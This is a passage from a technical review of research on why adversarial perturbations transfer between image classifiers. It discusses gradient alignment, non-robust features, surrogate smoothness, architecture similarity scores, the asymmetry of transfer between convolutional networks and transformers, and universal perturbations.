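| Pair of networks | Fooled the surrogate | Also fooled the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 |

The successful directions formed a continuous region. Random combinations of them fooled the fully connected victim network 89 per cent of the time and the convolutional one 63 per cent.

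The convolutional pair thus shared far fewer weak directions than the fully connected networks, whereas it should have shared more if convolution always promoted transfer. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of convolution, because the fully connected networks differed mainly in depth, while the convolutional ones had different filter sizes and layouts.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an image must move along an adversarial direction to reach a network's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The average distance was 1.64 for a fully connected network, and a second network's boundary lay only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation slightly longer than the minimum therefore usually crosses both boundaries.

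### Predictive patterns in the data

Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of this alignment. Tramèr and colleagues made a perturbation from data alone by taking the difference between the average image of a three and the average image of a seven. They then moved each test digit a distance of 4 along this difference, towards the wrong class. Accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 per cent for a linear model, from 99.3 to 43 per cent for a fully connected network, and from 99.9 to 76 per cent for a convolutional network. All three models were sensitive to this direction, though the convolutional network was much less so.

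The fullest version of this explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

$$
\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,
$$

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed perturbation:

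$$
\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .
$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Suppose $f$ is +1 or −1 and matches the label for 90 per cent of images. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a tiny perturbation can shift $f$ by 2 in either direction, the worst case is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the feature now points to the wrong class.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar data will learn similar non-robust features, and that a perturbation that reverses those features will make them all misclassify the image.

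### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which hardly anything else could teach a network the correct classes:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class. In one version the target was random, and in the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat had the target "deer".
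3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the ResNet-50 assign the image to the target class, with a total $\ell_2$ change of at most 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.
4. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label.

To a person, the result is a set of ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. They then trained new networks on it from scratch and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels. They did the same with a version of ImageNet that groups some of its categories into nine broad classes. Test accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

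| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random target classes | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Next class in the list | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. When the targets are random, a picture's visible content is almost unrelated to its label, so the network has to learn from the perturbations. However, the perturbations can also carry a little robust information about the target.

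The other version is a harder test because a network that learned to recognise the visible cats in the training set would call every cat in the test set a deer. Yet the new network gave the correct label for 43.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images and the next class in the list for only 16.2 per cent. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features. A network trained on those images gave the correct label for only 5.8 per cent of test images and the next class for 65.5 per cent.

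In a reply published with *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture from the old one. This addresses the objection that the new networks were only copying the old one, because a network with a different architecture cannot reproduce the old network's weights. It can still copy the old network's features, which is what their explanation requires.

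They also linked these features to transfer. They trained five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50, and separately measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks with the same five architectures. The architectures that learned more from the next-class images were also fooled more often. The pattern held for targeted attacks too.

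This is the most direct evidence in the study that architecture affects transfer. All five designs had access to the same perturbations, but some learned more from them than others. However, the experiment covered only five designs and does not identify which part of a design made the difference.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a network also has weaknesses of its own. The method adds a second goal to a targeted attack. At each step it lowers the loss

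$$
L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),
$$

where $f$ is the network under attack and the $f_i$ are ten other ResNet-18s trained on the same data from different initial weights. The first term pushes $f$ towards the target class. The second keeps the other networks' answers correct, which steers the perturbation away from features that they share with $f$.

Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not among the ten, and repeated the next-class experiment with them. The results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

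| Attack | Fooled $f$ | Fooled the new network | Retrained network: correct class | Retrained network: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new attack almost always fooled the network it was made for but rarely fooled others. Networks trained on its images learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels and learned nothing useful from the perturbations. Even with ordinary PGD, the network trained on the $\ell_\infty$ version learned more about the shifted labels than about the correct ones, so the balance between the two in the original experiment depends on the type and size of the perturbation.

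In a second example, the data contain no fragile patterns. The images are either nearly all black or nearly all white, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Once a ResNet-18 had fitted 99.9 per cent of the training labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer for almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels.

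In their published response, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They also think the result supports their account of transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer were the ones from which networks learned nothing useful. That is a fair reading, though Nakkiran deliberately selected perturbations that other networks resist. The two results are compatible if an ordinary attack changes both features that networks share and flaws specific to one network, and only the changes to the shared features transfer.

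### Features that other training methods do not use

All of these networks learned by predicting labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful to networks trained without labels. They tried three kinds of self-supervised training: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion training, which teaches it to remove noise.

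Their dataset came from a different procedure, which Ilyas and colleagues had also used. The procedure starts with an unrelated image and adjusts its pixels until a trained network's last internal layer responds to it as it does to a target image. The altered image gets the target's label. The new images contain mostly robust features if the network was adversarially trained, and mostly non-robust features if it was trained in the ordinary way.

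Li and colleagues trained networks on these images with each method, added a linear classifier and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The original study's results for label prediction alone correspond to ratios of 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones, so the large gap appears only with the other training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and do not describe the images in any general sense.

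This conclusion partly depends on what "useful" means. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it predicts labels, and such a feature may not help a network fill in missing patches. The non-robust features also came from a label-trained network, which gave label prediction an advantage. But features taken from self-supervised networks did not carry over to other training methods either. This result suggests that shared data is not enough for transfer, because the training method also affects which patterns a network learns. The same study found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between these methods.

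### Smoothness and alignment together

The alignment condition describes one short step, but most attacks take many steps, and the surrogate's gradient changes along the way. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability From Surrogate Training* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measures this change with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its largest eigenvalue, $\sigma$, is the highest curvature of the loss in any direction. A smooth model has a low average $\sigma$.

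If the curvature never exceeds $\sigma$ in size, a step of length $\epsilon$ changes the gradient by at most $\sigma\epsilon$. For example, if the gradient has length 2 and the step has length 0.5, then with $\sigma=0.4$ the gradient changes by at most 0.2 and keeps almost the same direction. With $\sigma=8$, it can change by 4, which is enough to reverse it. An attack on a surrogate with $\sigma=8$ may therefore follow small local variations in the loss that the victim does not have, which is the overfitting that momentum is meant to reduce.

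Zhang and colleagues combine smoothness and alignment in a lower bound on the probability of transfer. It has the form

$$
\Pr(\text{transfer})\ge C-k\sqrt{1-S},
$$

where $S$ is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients over all images and $k$ is positive. $C$ is larger when the surrogate is smoother, when both models are accurate and when the attack reliably fools the surrogate. Because $S$ is a worst case, the bound is better at showing which way each factor pushes than at predicting a success rate.

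Adversarial training can increase one of the two factors, smoothness, while reducing the other, gradient similarity. It teaches a network to classify images correctly after the worst perturbation of up to some size $\epsilon$. Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient is close to zero, so such a perturbation raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\sigma\epsilon^2$, where $\sigma$ is the curvature. Adversarial training keeps that rise small by reducing the curvature, which makes the network smoother. But it also trains the network on images that differ from ordinary ones, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this makes its gradients less similar to those of normally trained victim networks.

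In experiments, adversarial training with small perturbations reduced curvature sharply and alignment only slightly, and attacks from the resulting surrogates transferred better. With larger perturbations, curvature levelled off while alignment kept falling, and transfer became worse. This explains why slightly robust networks, but not very robust ones, make good surrogates.

Other training methods also show that neither smoothness nor alignment is enough alone. On CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon=8/255$, perturbations from ordinarily trained surrogates fooled a ResNet-50 in 79.9 per cent of cases. Label smoothing, which replaces each definite label with a slightly uncertain one, made the surrogates smoother but greatly reduced their alignment with the other models. At the strongest label smoothing setting, the success rate fell to 50.7 per cent. A direct penalty on long input gradients raised the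 rate from 79.9 to 96.0 per cent, and sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss, raised it to 97.5 per cent. Sharpness-aware minimisation made the surrogates much less smooth than the gradient penalty did, but improved their alignment.

These results weaken the advice from Demontis and colleagues that simpler surrogates are generally better. The surrogates all shared one architecture, so training alone produced a gap of almost 50 percentage points. Smoothness and alignment may not fully explain that gap, because each training method also changes other properties of a network.

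### How architecture selects among patterns

Architecture can still influence alignment, because training images usually contain more predictive patterns than a network needs. Suppose the images contain three faint patterns, A, B and C, which are perpendicular to each other and predict the label equally well. One network relies equally on A and B, a second relies equally on A and C, and a third relies only on C. All three networks are accurate and have learned from the same images.

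If each network adds up the patterns it uses, its gradient points along their sum. The cosine between the first and second networks' gradients is 0.5, and the cosine between the first and third networks' gradients is 0. With the earlier values of $\epsilon=0.5$ and a victim gradient of length 2, an attack on the first network raises the second network's loss by 0.5, well above the 0.3 the attack needs, but does not affect the third. An architecture that makes pattern A easy to learn would therefore promote transfer between networks that share it, provided that A is in the training data.

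Tramèr and colleagues produced an extreme case of this with real digits. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also multiply pairs of pixels, to distinguish threes from sevens. Perturbations transferred between the two models more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels in the centre of every image so that their signs were opposite in threes and the same in sevens, which meant the product of the two pixels revealed the label. The quadratic model learned to use this product, but the linear model could not, because no weighted sum of two pixels shows whether their signs match.

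Both retrained models were still easy to fool, but the same perturbation no longer worked on both. Changing the centre pixels fooled only the quadratic model, and an ordinary gradient perturbation fooled only the linear one. Fooling both models required combining the two perturbations. Both models used the same data, so the difference came from what each type of model could represent.

Real image networks seldom differ completely in which patterns they can represent. A convolutional network and a transformer, for example, can both represent most useful patterns, but they may not learn them equally easily, because the convolutional network's small shared filters and pooling favour some patterns over others.

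Networks with the same architecture can have different weaknesses. Nakkiran's new ResNet-18 had the same design and training data as the network under attack, yet it resisted nearly all the perturbations that avoided shared features. Measuring how much architecture contributes to transfer requires comparing networks of different designs while keeping the data and training method as constant as possible.

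## How much of transfer is due to architecture

Separating the effect of architecture from that of training requires networks of many designs and, for comparison, networks of one design that differ only in their training. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) assembled both in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They took 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79 and 83 per cent from a public library, excluding models that used extra training images, unusual image sizes or distillation (training one network on another's outputs). For every pair, they attacked each network and tested the altered images on the other. They used 5,000 images and 50 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of $\epsilon=8/255$, half the usual limit in transfer research.

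### A similarity score based on transfer

Let $x_A$ be image $x$ after an attack on network $A$, and let $X_{AB}$ be the set of images that both networks classify correctly before any attack. The score, called Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT), is

$$
\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\log\max\Big\{\varepsilon_s,\;\frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\big[\mathbb 1(A(x_B)\ne y)+\mathbb 1(B(x_A)\ne y)\big]\Big\}.
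$$

Each $\mathbb 1(\cdot)$ is 1 if the network gives a wrong label and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_s$ is a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. The sum gives the average of two success rates, in per cent. If perturbations from $A$ fool $B$ on 10 per cent of images and perturbations from $B$ fool $A$ on 20 per cent, the average is 15 and the score is the natural logarithm of 15, about 2.71. The maximum is $\log 100$, about 4.61. The formula excludes images that either network gets wrong without a perturbation, so ordinary errors do not inflate the score, unlike in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

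Hwang and colleagues report average scores over many pairs. Converting an average of logarithms back into a percentage gives a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean when pairs differ. Two pairs with rates of 5 and 45 per cent, for example, come out at 15 per cent instead of 25. The converted results are:

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50: score | ResNet-50: transfer, per cent | ViT-S: score | ViT-S: transfer, per cent |
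|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 4.23 | 69 | 4.21 | 67 |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 | 57 | 4.22 | 68 |
| Training regime | 3.27 | 26 | 3.44 | 31 |

ViT-S is a small vision transformer. The training regimes differ, for instance, in how they alter the training images or whether they use labels. The average score across the 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15 per cent.

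Two ResNet-50s with different initial weights thus fooled each other more than four times as often as two networks of different designs. But the 69 networks also differed in their training, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. If all 69 networks had been trained the same way, architecture would explain the whole fall from 69 to 15 per cent, a factor of 4.5. If their training had varied as much as that of the ResNet-50s in the last row, architecture would explain only the fall from 26 to 15 per cent, a factor of 1.7. The true factor is probably between these two, because the training of the 69 networks did vary, but the selection rules excluded training on extra images, and two of those ResNet-50s had learned from about a billion of them.

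The choice of attack made little difference to the scores. Hwang and colleagues recalculated them for eight representative networks with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those from PGD. An attack restricted to low frequencies also gave similar results. The pattern of similarities therefore evidently does not depend on the high-frequency part of the perturbations, even though self-attention tends to favour lower frequencies than convolution does.

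### Which parts of a design matter

Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components, such as its activation function, its input size and the design of its stem. They then fitted a regression model to predict how similar two networks are from the components in which they differ. To measure a component's importance, they shuffled its values and checked how much the predictions changed.

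Whether a network's base architecture was convolutional, transformer, fully connected, hybrid or designed by automated search mattered most. The stem mattered about as much as the normalisation layers, the activation function or the presence of attention. Whether a network used depthwise convolution hardly mattered. Depthwise convolution keeps both locality and weight sharing, so this result is expected if those two assumptions drive the similarity.

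The ranking of components is only approximate because they seldom vary independently. Networks that cut the image into patches also tend to use the same normalisation and activation function, so a regression can attribute the effect of one of these to another.

The researchers also sorted the networks into ten groups by similarity. Four of the groups show how poorly a simple division into convolutional networks and transformers fits:

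| Some members of the group | Stem |
|---|---|
| ViT-S, DeiT-S, ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S | patches of 16 by 16 pixels |
| Swin-T, Twins-SVT-S, ConvNeXt-T | patches of 4 by 4 pixels |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Wide ResNet-50 | overlapping 7 by 7 filters with a stride of 2 |
| ViT-B/32, RegNetX, HRNet | varied |

ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S consist mainly of fully connected layers and have no standard self-attention, yet their weaknesses resemble those of the small vision transformers. ConvNeXt-T is convolutional but is grouped with the transformer Swin-T, while ViT-B/32, a transformer with 32-pixel patches, is grouped with several convolutional networks. The stem, the part of the network that first processes the image, accounts for some of these groupings. It does not fully explain why ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T are grouped together, because ConvNeXt was also modelled on Swin and trained with a similar recipe.

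### A result that points to training instead

Li, Wang and colleagues, who had found that non-robust features are of little use to networks trained without labels, also concluded that the training method influences transfer much more than the architecture does. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested each set of perturbed images on all the other classifiers. Perturbations transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that were all trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods: with labels, by contrastive learning, by filling in hidden patches and by removing noise.

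Only the comparison between the label-trained and contrastive networks keeps the architecture roughly constant. Li, Wang and colleagues describe both as ResNet-50s, although their list of training settings gives a ResNet-18 for the contrastive one. The network that fills in patches is a small vision transformer, and the one that removes noise is a U-Net, a convolutional design for producing images. Poor transfer to or from these two could come from their architecture as well as their training.

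The two studies also differ in most other respects:

| | Hwang and colleagues | Li, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Attack | PGD, $\epsilon=8/255$ | AutoAttack, $\epsilon=4/255$ |
| Architectures compared | 69, of several families | three, all convolutional |
| Training methods compared | mostly variations on training with labels | with labels and three kinds without |
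| Classifier on self-supervised networks | not a focus of the comparison | a linear layer on a frozen network |
| Measure | errors on images both networks had right | accuracy on perturbed images |

Each study varied one factor widely and the other narrowly, and each found that the widely varied factor mattered more, so to that extent their findings do not conflict. Differences in measurement are unlikely to explain the poor transfer that Li, Wang and colleagues observed, because their measure counts the victim model's ordinary errors as well as those caused by the attack, which would make transfer look better.

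Three of the seven ViT-S training regimes in Hwang's study were self-supervised, so 15 of the 21 possible pairs of networks include at least one self-supervised network. The average score over all 21 pairs was 3.44. Even if the other six pairs had reached the maximum of 4.61, these 15 would have averaged 2.97, or about 20 per cent transfer. This lower limit is still above the 15 per cent average between architectures.

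Self-supervision therefore reduced transfer less in that experiment than a typical change of architecture did. But the networks' training may have differed less than in the CIFAR-10 study, where labels affected only the final linear layer. If Hwang and colleagues retrained the self-supervised networks fully with labels before attacking them, as is common on ImageNet, the networks would have become more alike.

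The attacker's objective also affects how much accuracy falls. In a separate test, Li, Wang and colleagues found that perturbations designed to raise the contrastive training loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5 to 70.3 per cent. A simpler objective, which pushed the network's internal response to the altered image away from its response to the original, reduced accuracy to 33.2 per cent. Attacking the classification loss directly reduced it to 0.8 per cent. The transfer comparisons used the classification loss throughout, so the choice of objective does not explain their results. It could, however, make training methods look more different in studies that attack each network through its own training objective.

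### Plain attacks on different victims

A real attacker usually has a particular victim in mind, and an average over many pairs of networks is then of little use. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2026 gives rates for individual victims at the more usual limit of $\epsilon=16/255$. These are the results for plain MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Victim | Kind | Success rate, per cent |
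|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | convolutional | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | convolutional | 37.4 |
| Swin | transformer with local windows | 28.1 |
| Visformer | hybrid | 26.2 |
| PiT | transformer with pooling | 22.5 |
| ViT | basic transformer | 14.5 |

The attack fooled every convolutional victim more often than any transformer or hybrid. On average, it fooled the three convolutional networks 49.6 per cent of the time and the three transformers 21.7 per cent. The order among the transformers also fits an architectural explanation, because Swin and PiT, which borrow local windows or pooling from convolutional designs, were easier to fool than the basic ViT. But the attack's success rate on Inception-v3 was closer to its rate on Swin than on VGG-16, so a network's family is only a rough guide to how easily it is fooled.

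One possible reason for the gap is that convolutional networks and transformers rely on different parts of an image. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used Grad-CAM, which estimates which regions support a network's prediction, to find the regions that mattered most to a ResNet-18, then covered them with random noise. As they covered more of these regions, accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent for other convolutional networks but by less than 10 per cent for transformers.

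That result fits the idea that convolutional networks share important regions with each other more than with transformers. It would also appear if transformers were less affected by patches of noise, wherever the noise was. Covering the regions that matter most to a transformer would help distinguish the two explanations, because only the first predicts that transformers would then be affected more than convolutional networks.

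### Transfer in the opposite direction

If similarity alone determined transfer, perturbations would work about equally well in both directions between two networks. They do not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, ran the same seven attacks on convolutional and transformer surrogates, with 1,000 images and $\epsilon=16/255$. The plainest of the seven, GI-MI, is MI-FGSM with a few preliminary steps to build up momentum. Its success rates, in per cent, were:

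| Surrogate | Inception-v3 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | ResMLP | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | (surrogate) | 59.7 | 56.3 | 67.6 | 35.6 | 20.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 63.8 | (surrogate) | 68.2 | 78.0 | 31.3 | 19.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.6 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 96.7 | (surrogate) |
| Swin-T | 49.5 | 60.7 | 64.6 | 72.4 | 69.3 | not tested |

Perturbations computed on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3 66.6 per cent of the time, against 20.4 per cent in the opposite direction. They fooled ResNet-101 75.6 per cent of the time, against 19.6 per cent in reverse. All seven attacks showed this asymmetry, though it was smaller for stronger attacks. With the study's new attack, for example, the rates were 84.1 per cent from ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3 and 56.7 per cent in reverse.

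The benchmark by Wang and colleagues offers only indirect support. Whenever ViT is the surrogate, it uses attacks designed for transformers, so it has no plain MI-FGSM result to compare with those from ResNet-50. One early attack of this kind, which ignores the gradient through the attention layers and perturbs randomly chosen patches, fooled the four convolutional victims 58.3 per cent of the time on average, and PiT and Swin 60.0 per cent of the time. With ViT as the surrogate, convolutional victims were about as easy to fool as other transformers, even though ViT shares more of its design with the transformers.

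### Good surrogates or easy victims

Perturbations may transfer well between convolutional networks because these networks are good surrogates, or merely because they are easy to fool. Tests that include a transformer can distinguish the two explanations, because perturbations made on a good surrogate should fool transformers too, while an easily fooled network should be vulnerable to perturbations made on any model.

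The results from Zhang, Wang and colleagues support the second explanation. Their convolutional surrogates seldom fooled ViT-B/16 with the plain attack, while all four convolutional victims were vulnerable to perturbations from both transformers. The results on DenseNet-121 are stronger evidence. ViT-B/16 fooled it in 77.8 per cent of cases, compared with 68.2 per cent for ResNet-101 and 56.3 per cent for Inception-v3. If shared convolutional assumptions were the main cause of transfer, the two convolutional surrogates should have fooled DenseNet-121 more often than ViT-B/16 did.

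The ResMLP column suggests that similarity still matters. ResMLP has no convolution beyond the patch-cutting stem it shares with ViT, and ViT-B/16 fooled it 96.7 per cent of the time, about three times as often as the convolutional surrogates did. Hwang and colleagues had placed a ResMLP in the same group as ViT-S. The advantage of ViT-B/16 over convolutional surrogates on convolutional victims also depends on the attack. With the strongest of the seven attacks, Inception-v3 fooled DenseNet-121 91.9 per cent of the time, while ResNet-101 fooled it 95.8 per cent of the time and ViT-B/16 90.8 per cent.

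Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, measured the strength of surrogates and the weakness of victims separately. They took six networks pretrained on ImageNet, froze them, and trained a new linear classifier on top of each for three smaller datasets. They then attacked every network with ten steps of PGD at $\epsilon=4/255$, using only images that all six classified correctly. For each surrogate, they combined its success rates against the other five networks into one score by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They did the same for each victim, using the rates at which the other five fooled it. The normalised scores on CIFAR-100 were:

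| Networks | Strength as surrogate | Weakness as victim |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| DeiT, ConViT and Swin (average) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 (average) | 0.59 | 0.96 |

The ResNets were the weakest surrogates and by far the easiest victims. The families differed more as victims than as surrogates, which again suggests that the asymmetry is due more to the convolutional networks' vulnerability than to any weakness as surrogates. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 but much weaker on STL-10, which has larger images.

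Li, Domico and colleagues call the middle group hybrids, but they included DeiT because it learned partly from a convolutional network's answers. Its only convolutional layer is the patch-cutting step, so its training, not its architecture, places it between the two families. Absolute success rates in this experiment are also hard to compare with those in others. At $\epsilon=8/255$, many of the networks were fooled on every image, whereas Hwang and colleagues found average transfer of only 15 per cent at that limit. The networks in this experiment may be unusually fragile because they were frozen, given a new linear classifier and applied to enlarged small pictures.

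### Why the direction matters

The alignment condition helps to explain how transfer between two networks can be stronger in one direction than the other. A small transferred step raises the victim's loss by about $\epsilon\|g_v\|_2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two networks' gradients and $\|g_v\|_2$ is the length of the victim's gradient. Swapping the surrogate and the victim changes $\|g_v\|_2$ but not $\theta$.

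Suppose the cosine between the two networks' gradients is 0.3, the perturbation size $\epsilon$ is 0.5, and each network changes its answer when its loss rises by 0.3. If the convolutional network's gradient has length 4 and the transformer's has length 1, a perturbation from the transformer raises the convolutional network's loss by 0.6 and succeeds, while one from the convolutional network raises the transformer's loss by only 0.15 and fails. In this approximation, the asymmetry comes entirely from the difference in the victims' sensitivity, so it doesn't measure how similar the networks are.

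The formula cannot explain why ViT-B/16 was a better surrogate than Inception-v3 against DenseNet-121, because the victim's sensitivity was the same in both cases. Either ViT-B/16's gradients were better aligned with the victim's, or they changed less over the ten steps of the attack. The second possibility would fit the finding that smoother surrogates produce more transferable perturbations. It would also fit the fact that ViT-B/16 lost most of its advantage under stronger attacks, which average over nearby points or look for flat regions of the loss.

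A good surrogate can still be an easy victim. In an early comparison of 18 ImageNet models, Su and colleagues (2018) found that perturbations computed on VGG networks transferred best. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) also reports particularly strong results with VGG-16 as the surrogate, an average success rate of 98.4 per cent, and suggests that VGG learns simpler and more generic features. That rate comes from a much stronger attack, which searches the internal representation of an image-generating model instead of changing pixels directly. Yet VGG-16 was the easiest victim in the MI-FGSM results above, while ViT was the hardest.

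### Age, accuracy and training recipe

None of these comparisons shows that convolution itself makes a network more vulnerable to transferred perturbations. The convolutional networks in the benchmark date from between 2014 and 2018, and the transformers from 2020 and 2021. Training recipes improved in between, and many of the transformers are accurate partly because of those improvements. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe handles shuffled images much better than one trained with the original recipe, and it might also be harder to fool.

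Older networks also make more errors on unperturbed images, which inflates their measured attack success rates in the benchmark and in the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. But these errors can hardly explain differences of more than 40 percentage points. Li, Domico and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding images that any network misclassified, and still found a large asymmetry. Even on the remaining images, though, a less accurate network may be less certain of its answer and easier to push into an error.

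Hwang and colleagues had the best control for accuracy, since the accuracies of their networks were all within four percentage points of each other. But their score averages the two directions of attack, so it cannot show whether the asymmetry remains when accuracy is similar.

Training can also change how well perturbations transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, even when the architectures stay the same. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared surrogates with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained surrogates produced more effective perturbations in both directions. A difference in transfer between a convolutional surrogate and a transformer surrogate may therefore be partly due to training.

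Convolutional networks also differ in how easily transferred attacks fool them. In tests on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that transfer was less consistent between convolutional networks, of which ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool, than between vision transformers, where it was between 91.1 and 93.4 per cent for every pair. ResNet-50 was also the convolutional network that the ViT-based attack in the benchmark fooled least often, at 47.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for VGG-16.

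ConvNeXt would make a useful test case because it is convolutional but has a modern design and training recipe. If perturbations from ResNet-50 fooled it about as rarely as they fool Swin, the older networks' weakness would more likely come from their age and training than from convolution. Convolution would be a stronger suspect if they fooled ConvNeXt as often as they fool VGG-16. Hwang groups ConvNeXt with Swin, which suggests they would rarely fool it, but that grouping does not separate perturbations tested on ConvNeXt from perturbations computed on it.

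## Perturbations that work across images and networks

Most transfer attacks fit a perturbation to one image and one surrogate network. Using a fixed pattern across images tests the architectural explanation in a different way. If the pattern fools many networks that were not used to design it, those networks share a weakness. If it was designed without any trained network, its success cannot depend on how closely the target network resembles a surrogate.

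A large enough perturbation can fool a network just by hiding the object, so each success rate should be compared with the rate for random noise of similar size. Most of the studies below report a fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the researchers add the perturbation. Unlike the benchmark's attack success rate, the fooling rate excludes errors the network would have made anyway.

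### One pattern for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built a single pattern $v$ by going through a set of photographs one at a time. If adding $v$ already changed a photograph's label, they moved on to the next. Otherwise they found the smallest extra change $\Delta v_i$ that would push the photograph over the network's decision boundary, and updated the pattern:

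$$
v\leftarrow P_\xi\,(v+\Delta v_i),
$$

where $P_\xi$ brings the result back within the size limit $\xi$. They used 10,000 photographs and allowed each pixel to change by up to 10 of the 255 brightness steps, less than the usual 16. The finished patterns changed the labels of 78 to 94 per cent of new photographs on the networks they were made for. The table also gives the fooling rates on other networks, in per cent:

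| Pattern made on | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93 | 74 | 40 | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| VGG-F | 72 | 94 | 42 | 42 | 48 | 47 |
| VGG-16 | 56 | 63 | 78 | 73 | 57 | 63 |
| VGG-19 | 57 | 64 | 74 | 78 | 54 | 58 |
| GoogLeNet | 44 | 46 | 39 | 40 | 79 | 46 |
| ResNet-152 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 51 | 84 |

VGG-F and CaffeNet are both early eight-layer networks, and VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ only in depth. Transfer within these two pairs averages 73 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for all other combinations of different networks. Networks with similar designs therefore share more of the weakness, but quite different convolutional networks also share much of it.

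Random noise fools networks far less often. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that noise within the same limit fooled these six networks only 8 to 13 per cent of the time. Such noise seldom reaches the limit at any pixel, so it is weaker overall than an optimised pattern. But when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two at equal $\ell_2$ norm, the universal pattern still fooled CaffeNet on 85 per cent of images, and random noise on 10 per cent.

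They explain the difference by the shape of the decision boundary. For each of many photographs, they found the direction of the shortest path across the boundary. A small number of dimensions accounted for most of these directions, which would explain how a single pattern can do much better than noise. A random combination of the 100 most important dimensions fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38 per cent of new images. However, there is no single universal direction. When the researchers shuffled the photographs and started again, they got a new pattern almost perpendicular to the old one, with a cosine of at most 0.1.

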